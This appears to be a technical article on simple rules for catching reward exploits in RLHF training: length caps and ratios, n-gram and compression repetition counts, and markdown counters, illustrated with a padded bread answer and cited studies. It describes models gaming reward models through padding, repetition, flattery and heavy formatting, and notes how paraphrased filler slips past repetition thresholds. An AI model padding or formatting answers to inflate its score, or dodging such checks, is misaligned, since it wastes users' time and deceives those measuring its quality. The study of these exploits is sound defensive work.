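# Length, repetition and formatting rules for catching known reward exploits in RLHF

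## What is a reward exploit, and why look for one with simple rules?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. This last step is the weak point, because the language model can often raise its score with longer answers, repeated points, bullet lists and compliments to the user, without improving its advice. Simple counting rules can catch some of these habits.

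### From preference pairs to a trained policy

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about an early RLHF project, lists four steps: train an initial model, collect human comparisons of outputs, train a reward model on those comparisons, and fine-tune the initial model with reinforcement learning to get a high reward. The initial model is usually called the SFT model, after the supervised fine-tuning that produced it.

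Each comparison is a preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a mark against the answer that the annotator preferred. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. To tie these numbers to people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give it as

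$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

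The language model being trained is called the policy. It samples an answer (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each reward with a forecast from a separate model, raises the probability of answers that score above the forecast, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no forecasting model and instead samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1.25, so training makes the last answer more likely and the other three less likely. This reinforces whatever raised the last answer's score, even if it didn't make the answer better.

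A further term holds the policy near its starting point. In the notation of Singhal and colleagues, PPO maximises

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the SFT model, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. They used 0.04 as their standard price and 0.12 as a high one. The paper behind OpenAI's page, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives the term two purposes. It keeps the policy exploring instead of settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps rollouts close to the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

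Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers, replaces human annotators. It also lists rubric grading, where a judge marks an answer against written criteria. Both are cheaper than human annotators, but the reward inherits the judge's blind spots. A rule that counts bullet points works about the same whichever kind of scorer rewards them.

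### A higher score for the same answer

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge or a rubric. It stands in for the gold preference, the best available verdict on real quality, which is usually careful human judgement. A reward exploit is a feature that raises the proxy reward without making the answer better. This is slightly broader than the usual definition of "reward hacking", which requires real quality to fall, because an exploit may do no damage beyond wasting the reader's time. Wang and colleagues, for instance, reserve "reward hacking" for optimisation that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective.

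Take an invented case. A user asks: does bread stay fresh longer in the fridge? A plain answer would be:

No, bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. It's better to keep what you will eat in two or three days at room temperature and freeze the rest.

Here is a padded answer, with its markdown marks left visible:

```
Great question! It's smart of you to think about this.

Bread generally goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter.

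### Key points

- **Fridge:** Bread goes stale faster in the fridge.
- **Counter:** Keep bread at room temperature for two or three days.
- **Freezer:** Freeze the rest of the bread.

In summary, it's important to note that bread goes stale faster in the fridge, so keep bread at room temperature for two or three days and freeze the rest. I hope this helps!
```

The padded answer gives the same advice in 97 words instead of 29. It is arguably a bit worse, because it omits the word "no".

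Suppose a reward model gives the plain answer 1 and the padded answer 2. A developer can learn almost nothing from the 2 alone, because an answer that explained how starch in bread firms up in the cold might also have scored 2 and deserved it. The score also has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Averaging over thousands of rollouts doesn't fix the problem, because the average rises both when answers improve and when padding spreads.

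Telling a reward exploit from a real improvement requires the gold preference, which nobody has during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the gold reward as a quantity that is never observed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

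For best-of-n sampling (draw $n$ answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score) their gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance it is back to zero, which means answers no better than those from the untrained policy. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different form with the same rise and fall.

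Gao and colleagues found that the KL term in these runs acted much like early stopping. The policy moved less far from the SFT model, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, staying close to the SFT model limits how much exploitation can happen but does not separate good changes from bad ones.

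The paper uses answer length as its example of what goes wrong. Longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, with the policy since moving on to lengths where that is no longer true. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model learned to reward length instead of information. The paper adds that in other experiments, policies gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones. It also acknowledges that its synthetic setup, which uses a model as the gold standard, cannot show cases where human annotators are themselves misled by padding.

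### What a rule offers and what it takes for granted

A rule is a short piece of code that checks the text of an answer for one listed feature, such as too many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a repeated run of words, a high count of bullets, or a phrase like "great question". If it finds the feature, it flags the answer. A rule needs no new human labels and takes very little compute compared with generating the answer, so it can run on every rollout, while human reviewers could only sample a few. A developer who wonders why an answer was flagged can also look at the text that triggered the rule, whereas a reward model's score doesn't show what caused it.

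A simple rule depends on two conditions. Somebody must already know about the exploit, because a rule finds only what its author thought to list. The feature it checks must also be a fair sign of the exploit. Padding makes an answer longer, for example, but so does thoroughness. Every rule of this kind will produce some false positives, which are answers flagged for a feature that did no harm or even helped.

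How much false positives matter depends on how the flag is used, and discussions of these rules often conflate three different uses.

*Flagging one answer* marks it for attention. A developer might log the padded bread answer, or read it alongside fifty others that triggered the same rule. A mistaken flag wastes a minute of the developer's time.

*Penalising an answer* changes the training signal by subtracting an amount from the reward when a flag fires. With a penalty of 1.5, the padded answer's reward drops from 2 to 0.5, below the plain answer's 1, and the policy shifts towards plain answers. Each time the rule misfires, the penalty teaches the policy to avoid something useful. The penalty also gives the policy an incentive to find padding that the rule does not detect.

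*Correcting an average* adjusts the overall comparison between two models without judging any single answer. An evaluator compares the models over thousands of questions, uses a regression to estimate how much of one model's lead is associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers, and reports the lead with that part removed. The regression uses only counts from each answer, such as its length and the number of formatting elements. The risk is that if the extra length did make the answers better, the correction removes credit the model earned.

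So evidence that a rule works in one of these roles is only weak evidence that it works in the others. For example, a word count that works well for adjusting a leaderboard could work badly as a penalty.

### Dull replies, repeated trigrams and stock phrases

The idea is older than RLHF for large language models. Chatbots of the mid-2010s often replied "I don't know" to nearly anything, and two of them talking to each other soon fell into repetitive loops. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues wrote a reward to discourage this. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a review of the field, describes it as the first attempt to train conversational replies end to end by reinforcement learning. A quarter of the reward's weight penalised a turn according to how likely it made a response from a hand-written list of eight dull replies.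 Another quarter penalised a speaker whose consecutive turns were too similar, and the remaining half rewarded coherence.

Li and colleagues measured the results with simpler rules. They ended a simulated dialogue when a speaker produced one of eight listed phrases, or when two consecutive turns by one speaker shared more than 80% of their words. They note that the phrase list gives both false positives and false negatives but works well enough in practice. Dialogues lasted 4.48 turns on average, against 3.40 for the model before this training. The comparison is a little circular, because the reward had discouraged much the same things that the rules detected. Human judgments are better evidence, and judges preferred the new model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the old model's 12%. On single replies the two were nearly level, at 40% and 36%.

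The penalty also failed to prevent longer loops, because it compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. In some dialogues, the two speakers repeatedly asked each other's name and age.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to maximise ROUGE, a score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. Training on ROUGE alone raised the main score on news articles from 38.30 to 41.16, but human raters' readability score for the summaries fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of ten. In one printed example, the top-scoring of three summaries trails off into "In. . . And. ." When the researchers rewarded overlap in word pairs instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

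Paulus and colleagues used a rule against repetition, but it did not change the reward. They noticed that the reference summaries in their data almost never contained the same trigram (three words in a row) twice, so they barred the model from repeating any trigram at test time. They repaired readability by mixing the ROUGE reward with ordinary supervised training, which brought the rating to 7.04. But the reasoning behind the ban also applies to flags, which can mark text as suspect when a feature appears well above its usual rate in good text. Others soon put such rules into the reward. *A novel repetition normalized adversarial reward for headline generation* (2019) used a ROUGE score with a deduction for repetition, and *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023) penalised replies that resembled those on a hand-made list of dull ones.

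*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found the same problem in a reward learned from human preferences. The OpenAI team optimised summaries increasingly hard against their reward model and asked people to judge the results. Human preference rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries repeated the same stock phrases across unrelated posts. A check for repeats inside a single summary could easily have missed these phrases, since each may occur only once per summary. A list of known phrases, or a count across many rollouts, would have caught them.

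Whether such rules are worth running today depends on how much of the reward gain the listed features explain and how often a flagged feature makes the answer better, as a numbered list does for a recipe. Length alone can explain nearly all of the gain. In one of the settings that Singhal and colleagues studied, 2% of the gain was left once they compared answers of similar length.

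## How are excess length and repeated content flagged?

The hard part of a length rule is deciding how many words are too many, because a yes-or-no question may need thirty and a recipe four hundred. A developer can fix the limit in advance or compare each answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt. Limits on repetition are also hard to set, though less so, because good text contains some repetition too.

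### Measuring excess length

The simplest rule flags any answer longer than a fixed number of tokens. A hard cutoff treats an answer one token over the limit like an answer twice as long, so some developers phase the penalty in. DAPO, an open recipe for reinforcement learning from 2025, does this with a term that Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write as

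$$S(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le \ell_T - \ell_C \\[4pt] \dfrac{\ell_T - \ell_C - \ell}{\ell_C} & \text{if } \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell \le \ell_T \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_T \end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\ell_T$ the cap and $\ell_C$ the width of a warning zone below the cap. With a cap of 4,000 tokens and a zone of 1,000, an answer of 3,500 tokens gets −0.5 and anything over 4,000 gets −1.

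A cap applies the same limit to every question. Without its markdown marks, the padded bread answer has 83 words and the plain one 32 (not 97 and 29, as stated earlier). Any cap loose enough for ordinary questions lets both through. A cap also flags long answers to questions that need them. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO and measured its answers to two sets of competition problems. The answers averaged 5,788 tokens on MATH500 and 12,885 on the harder AIME 2024, so a cap of 8,000 would be well above the first average and well below the second. When the researchers enforced caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens during training, scores on AIME fell by more than six points while scores on MATH500 hardly changed. They also point out that the right length changes as the policy learns, while a fixed cap stays the same.

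The threshold therefore has to depend on the prompt. One way is to divide by the length of the SFT model's answer to the same prompt:

$$\rho = \frac{\ell(y)}{\ell(y_{\mathrm{SFT}})}$$

and to flag answers with a ratio above, say, 2. If the plain bread answer came from the SFT model, the padded one has a ratio of 83/32, or about 2.6. The SFT model doesn't change during training, so a developer can generate its answers once and store their lengths. A single sample makes a shaky baseline, since a model may answer the same question in 30 words one time and 90 the next, and the median of several samples is safer. The rule suits chat better than mathematics, where training may be supposed to teach the model to work for longer than it used to.

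Averaged over many prompts, the same ratio measures how far the whole policy has drifted. Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model from Alibaba, with its thinking mode switched off, against a reward model. Its answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, answers on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Since answers at least doubled in length both times but only one score improved, a high ratio is little more than a reason to read some of the answers.

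The other rollouts in a GRPO group give a developer more lengths to compare with at no extra cost. A common measure is how many standard deviations an answer lies above the group's average length:

$$z_i = \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Suppose four rollouts for the bread question have 32, 35, 40 and 83 words. The average is 47.5 and the standard deviation 20.7, so the padded answer has a $z$ of 1.72. There are variants. Li, Lou and colleagues divide each length by the group average, which gives 1.75 here. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used the position between the group's shortest and longest answers,

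$$0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

so that a correct answer gets +0.5 if it is the shortest and −0.5 if it is the longest. (Incorrect answers can lose by this term but cannot gain.)

In a group of $G$ answers, no $z$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. With four rollouts the maximum is 1.73, so a threshold of 2 never flags anything. The Kimi formula, by contrast, penalizes even trivial differences in length, since the longest correct answer gets −0.5 even if it has 101 tokens and the shortest has 100.

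A bigger weakness is that the group's average length shifts as the policy changes. Once all four rollouts pad the bread answer to eighty-odd words, each is about average and the rule flags none of them. Comparison with the SFT model still catches this, so it makes sense to log both comparisons.

The last length rule computes the correlation between length and reward within each group. If the four bread answers score 1, 1, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.99. Four points with one outlier are weak evidence, so the correlation is useful only when averaged over hundreds of prompts. Computing it within groups holds the question fixed. Across different prompts, length and reward can correlate merely because some questions call for longer answers and also happen to get higher scores.

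This correlation cannot flag an individual answer, but it shows whether longer answers are currently earning more, and there is a theoretical reason to watch it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, analyse an idealised training step that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For a small step size $\beta$, they prove that average quality changes by roughly $\beta$ times the covariance of quality and reward. Nothing in the algebra requires the quantity to be quality. With length in its place, the result is

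$$\Delta \bar{\ell} \approx \beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(\ell, R)$$

The covariance in the bread group is 8.9, so a step with $\beta = 0.1$ lengthens the average answer by about 0.9 words. Real GRPO updates are messier, but a positive covariance that persists for many steps is a good reason to expect longer answers, though it doesn't show that the extra length is padding.

### Why answers grow

When responses grow longer during training, the reward is often at fault, but the growth can also come from the task. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), usually called the "Dr. GRPO" paper, starts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's reasoning improved as its answers lengthened, and on a hard problem some of that length is real reasoning.

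The "Dr. GRPO" paper also identifies a cause in the training loss, separate from what the reward favours. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how hard training pushes the probability of the answer's tokens up or down. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller push.

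Take an invented group of two wrong answers with reward 0 and two right ones with reward 1. The advantages are −1 and +1.

| Answer | Tokens | Push per token, averaging within each answer first | Push per token, averaging over all 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.0025 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.00025 | −0.0005 |
| Right, short | 100 | +0.0025 | +0.0005 |
| Right, long | 800 | +0.0003 | +0.0005 |

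If two wrong answers earn the same reward but one is ten times as long, averaging over the tokens within each answer discourages every token of the short one ten times as strongly. The "Dr. GRPO" paper warns that incorrect answers may grow longer and longer because of this weaker per-token penalty on long ones. Among correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

The proposed repair is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). In the version Motwani and colleagues used, the loss sums the token terms without dividing by the answer's length, and the advantage is the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. In *Gazal-R1*, a report on a medical model, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used DAPO's solution, which divides the sum by the total number of tokens in the group, as in the table's last column.

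Sources disagree about which kind of averaging is at fault. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames averaging over all tokens. When answers get longer but accuracy stays flat, Verma recommends averaging within each answer first, which is the step that Dr. GRPO removes. Verma's reason is that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens. But the table shows that this happens when the loss is averaged within each answer, not when it is averaged over all tokens.

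Verma has a point about overall influence. With averaging over all tokens, the 1,000-token answer supplies half of the tokens in the update, and a developer may not want one rambling answer to matter that much. But this is a separate complaint from the one about thin penalties, and the book's chapter on the subject gives no measured lengths to settle the matter. The Dr. GRPO account looks right on the arithmetic. Either way, Verma's more general advice to check which average the training software uses before blaming anything else still holds.

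A rule that changes the reward cannot remove this bias. If a developer subtracts a penalty from the long wrong answer's reward, the loss divides that penalty by 1,000 as well. The penalty may slow the growth, but it then has to be sized to compensate for a fault in the loss.

Plotting the average length of answers that score above their group's average reward, and of those that score below it, helps to tell the causes apart. If most of the growth is in the low-scoring answers and the covariance of length and reward is near zero, the loss is the more likely cause. If length and reward rise together within groups, the developer should check the reward, and then whether the longer answers are better. This is an inference from the arithmetic above, and a real run may well have both problems.

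### Counting repeated content

Most repetition rules start from n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The basic measure is the share of n-grams in an answer that are distinct. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which describes a model for detecting forged images and text, gives a complete penalty of this kind, with $n = 3$ and a maximum of −1.0:

$$R_{\mathrm{rep}} = -1.0 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct trigrams}}{\text{total number of trigrams}}\right)$$

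The padded bread answer, in lower case with markdown and punctuation removed, is treated as one stream of 83 words. It has 81 trigrams, one starting at each word except the last two. Of these, 63 are distinct and 18 repeat an earlier one. The repeats come from "goes stale faster in the fridge", which occurs three times, and from the advice about room temperature and freezing, which occurs twice. The repeated share is 18/81, or 22%, so the penalty is −0.22. The plain answer has 30 trigrams with no repeats, so it gets no penalty.

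The rule ranks the two answers correctly, but its penalty is too small to change the outcome in the example from the first section. There the padded answer scored 2 and the plain one 1, and after the penalty the padded answer still scores higher, by 1.78 to 1. *OmniVL-Guard* pairs its constant of −1.0 with a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting, and the same constant may have almost no effect on a reward model with a wider range of scores.

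Some repetition is normal, since phrases like "in the fridge" or "one of the" recur in any careful text, and more of them recur in longer texts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a paper on training small reasoning models, therefore applies a linear penalty only once the repeated share passes a preset threshold. A threshold of 20% would catch the padded bread answer, but one of 25% would miss it. A sensible threshold is above the repeated share measured in nearly all good answers of similar length and kind.

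*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a repetition penalty that applies to particular tokens instead of the whole answer. The algorithm goes through the answer from the start, records each n-gram, and gives a fixed penalty to every token in an n-gram that repeats an earlier one. The developer chooses the n-gram size and the penalty.

This algorithm marks 26 of the 83 words in the padded answer when it uses trigrams and treats each word as a token. Twenty of the marked words are in the closing "In summary" sentence, which has 29 words. An advantage over a single score for the whole answer is that the training signal penalizes the repetition but not the first statement of each point.

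A cruder rule flags an answer when any n-gram occurs more than a set number of times. With a limit of two, "goes stale faster" is enough to flag the padded answer. The trigram ban that Paulus and colleagues used for summaries amounts to a limit of one. The rule is good at finding loops, where one phrase repeats many times, but with a limit of two it misses an answer that contains twenty different sentences twice each.

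Compression measures repetition without requiring a choice of $n$. A program like gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. The rule divides the compressed size by the original size and flags answers whose ratio is unusually low. It detects repeats of any length, from a phrase to a whole paragraph. It is unreliable for short answers, where the compressor has little earlier text to point back to and its fixed overhead takes up much of the output. The ratio also depends on the language and type of text, so it is only comparable between answers that share both.

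Duplicate-sentence rules compare whole sentences, matching each one with the most similar earlier sentence and flagging the pair if the similarity is above a threshold. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses this kind of matching to penalise reasoning steps that add little information. The simplest similarity measure is word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The padded answer's first bullet point has seven distinct words, all of which appear in the sentence about bread near the top. That sentence has four others, so the overlap is 7/11, or 0.64.

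The trigram rule catches the repetition in the closing summary, but the sentence rule misses it. The summary's overlap with the closest earlier sentence is only 0.37, because it combines three bullet points and none of them accounts for most of its words. A developer can also measure similarity with a language model's numerical representation of each sentence, which captures shared meaning as well as shared words. This takes more computation and makes the reason for a flag harder to see.

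### Rewarding length invites repetition

If a reward favours long answers, repeating a phrase is one of the easiest ways for a model to increase it. Adly and colleagues encountered this problem while training Gazal-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, to answer multiple-choice medical questions.

The researchers had first used DAPO's gradual length penalty to keep answers short, and the average answer fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465. Some of the shorter answers were badly written and contained what looked like hallucinations. Late in the run, the length became unstable and then dropped sharply. The researchers decided that the penalty was suppressing reasoning the model needed.

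They then switched to a reward from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that treats right and wrong answers differently. It follows a cosine curve,

$$\eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{t\pi}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the answer's length, $T$ the maximum length, and the reward slides from $\eta_{\max}$ for a very short answer to $\eta_{\min}$ for one of maximum length. Right answers follow the curve as written, so shorter ones earn more. For wrong answers the two ends swap places and longer ones earn more, in the hope that a model that is getting a question wrong will explore further.

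A length-based reward can encourage repetition. Suppose the reward for a wrong answer rises linearly from −1 at zero length to −0.5 at the maximum of 1,000 tokens. A wrong answer of 500 tokens scores −0.75, but the model can raise that to −0.5 by repeating itself until it reaches 1,000 tokens, without correcting the answer. Adly and colleagues saw the model repeating phrases artificially once it was optimising for length-based rewards, and they added a penalty on repeated trigrams above a threshold. Their report is good evidence that the problem occurs, but they don't say how common the repetition was.

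The penalty didn't make the training stable either. Around step 526, the model began putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler, though it recovered with further training. Bolding a series of different words creates no repeated trigrams once the asterisks are stripped.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025), another project on medical reasoning, has a cleaner test. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with a reward that adapts the length of answers, once with an n-gram penalty and once without. Without the penalty, the model repeated itself until it reached the 1,024-token limit, and its average accuracy over six medical benchmarks was 13.26%. With the penalty, accuracy was 55.59% and answers averaged 64 tokens. Ordinary GRPO gave 56.72% at 410 tokens. Qwen-2.5 models didn't loop under the same training, so they needed no penalty. A length-related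 reward that works with one model may therefore cause repetition in another.

Repetition can also rise when length is not part of the reward. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and measured n-gram repetition with a public tool called slop-score, where lower is better. The model's score rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 after training on a judge's marks against a fixed rubric. It scored 7.52 when instead trained with the researchers' own method, which has the judge choose the better of two stories and introduces the rubric's criteria one at a time.

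Fixed-rubric training raised repetition by 18%, and the alternative cut it by 35% without a repetition rule in the reward. These are single figures without error bars, on a scale useful only for comparing the three models. They suggest that a repetition count can be used to monitor a reward that wasn't designed with repetition in mind. On one benchmark, an LLM judge preferred the fixed-rubric model's stories to the original model's 57.5% of the time, so a developer who looked only at that win rate would have missed the extra repetition.

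### What trips the rules and what gets past them

Some repetition in fiction and songs is deliberate. A story may end by repeating its opening line, and a song has a chorus. Other writing repeats for practical reasons. Code reuses names and constructions, and the rows of a table often share most of their words. A contract repeats "the Tenant shall not" because different wording might change the meaning.

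Developers can avoid many of these false positives by removing code blocks, tables and quotations before counting. For poems and legal drafting, it's probably better to switch the rule off or compare the output with human examples of the same form.

N-gram rules don't catch paraphrase. "Refrigeration speeds up staling" repeats the point that bread goes stale faster in the fridge, but the two share no words. Adding such sentences lowers the share of repeated trigrams, because each new trigram adds to the total. The padded bread answer has 18 repeats among 81 trigrams. Ten more words of reworded filler would make that 18 among 91, or 19.8%, which is below a 20% threshold. The answer would also grow from 2.6 to 2.9 times the length of the plain answer, so a length rule is worth running alongside the repetition rule.

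## How is excess formatting flagged?

Chat models format their answers with markdown, plain-text marks that chat interfaces display as headers, bold text and bullet points. The length and repetition rules mostly don't track these marks, so they have to be counted separately.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) paired answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy rewards. Structured formatting and bulleted key points appeared mainly in the answers with the higher proxy reward, which is good reason to suspect excess formatting as an exploit. Rules that count formatting elements are easy to write, but a high count is hard to interpret because formatted answers are usually longer too and some questions need the structure.

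### Counting the marks

Each counter looks for a pattern in the text. These are the results for the 83-word padded bread answer. The plain answer scores zero on every row.

| Feature | What the rule counts | Count | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | Lines starting with one to six # signs and a space | 1 | 1.2 |
| List items | Lines starting with a hyphen, asterisk or number | 3 | 3.6 |
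| Bold spans | Stretches of text between double asterisks | 3 | 3.6 |
| Paragraph breaks | Blank lines between blocks of text | 4 | 4.8 |
| Exclamation marks | Each "!" | 2 | 2.4 |
| Emojis | Characters that Unicode lists as emojis | 0 | 0 |

Definitions vary, so counts from different projects may not be comparable. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) counts every double asterisk, which gives 6 for this answer because each bold span has one at either end.

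The counter has to remove code blocks first. In Python, a line that begins with # is a comment, so a script with ten such comments would register as ten headers. Double asterisks, which mark bold text in markdown, raise a number to a power in Python, and an exclamation mark means "not" in many programming languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) excluded all code blocks from its markdown counts for coding answers because # comments would be counted as headers.

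The last column of the table is density, the count divided by the answer's length. A raw count tends to grow with length even if the style stays the same. A 1,500-word guide with 15 bullets has five times as many list items as the padded bread answer, but only 1 per 100 words. In a short answer, though, a single mark can make the density high. If a user asks for the category of a news headline and the model replies "Arts & Culture" in bold, that is one bold span in three words, or 33 per 100. It's probably best to flag an answer only when both the count and the density are high for that kind of prompt.

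### Which marks raise the score

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much several reward models and one LLM judge favoured each formatting feature. For each feature, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a second version of each without it. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, differing mainly in that feature. The skew rate is how often the scorer preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A scorer that ignored the feature would have a skew rate near 50%.

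| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% |

(The figure for GPT-4 and lists may be slightly high. The paper's own breakdown into wins and ties works out at 71%.)

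All six scorers favoured bold, but the results for emojis range from 15% to 97%. A developer who penalised emojis while training against FsfairX would be penalising something the reward already discouraged. These scorers are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on whichever scorer is in use. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, though not formatting bias. Its preference for bold was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger.

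Human preferences were similar but usually weaker. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, and the preferred ones more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239 words. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. The human figures are weaker evidence about formatting itself, because the voters never compared the same answer with and without formatting. The models that write better answers may simply use more markdown.

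In two chosen examples, formatting reversed GPT-4's verdict. One question asked for the length of a building's shadow, and both answers gave the correct length. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous answer above the simpler one until the researchers added bold to the simpler one, which then moved to the top. Because the examples were chosen, they don't show how often this happens.

A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on a preference dataset with all the bold and list answers removed. It scored bold answers higher 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the rate for bold rose to 88%. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%, and ten times as many of these pairs only raised it to 79.5%.

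### From a biased reward to a formatted policy

The same researchers then optimised answers against reward models like these. Best-of-n sampling had a moderate effect. With a reward model biased towards both features, increasing $n$ raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. The study compared PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. In the offline version of DPO, the reward model ranks one batch of answers from the SFT model. In the iterative version, the policy writes new answers in each of three rounds. The number of calls to the reward model was the same.

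The SFT model used bold in 0.37% of its answers. That share rose to 4.2% after offline DPO, 26.9% after iterative DPO and 22.7% after PPO. Lists appeared in 27% of the SFT model's answers, 45% after offline DPO, 56% after iterative DPO and 47% after PPO. Bold probably increased less with offline DPO because its fixed batch of SFT answers contains almost no bold to reward. When training instead uses new answers from the policy, any increase in bold gives the next round more bold answers to reinforce.

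The researchers planted the bias on purpose, so the experiment is better evidence of how amplification works than of how large it usually is. The iterative policy also seems to have improved in other ways. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.06%, although the judge was GPT-4, which is itself biased toward bold text.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues saw formatting increase without deliberately inducing it. They trained one reward model on the English parts (general, science and code) of HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's set of more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons, and another on its multilingual part. They used an earlier NVIDIA reward model as a baseline. They then trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against each reward model. The table gives average counts per answer on the Arena Hard benchmark. The last two columns are densities, calculated by dividing the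 averages.

| Policy | Characters | Headers | Bold | List items | Bold per 1,000 characters | List items per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| English reward model | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
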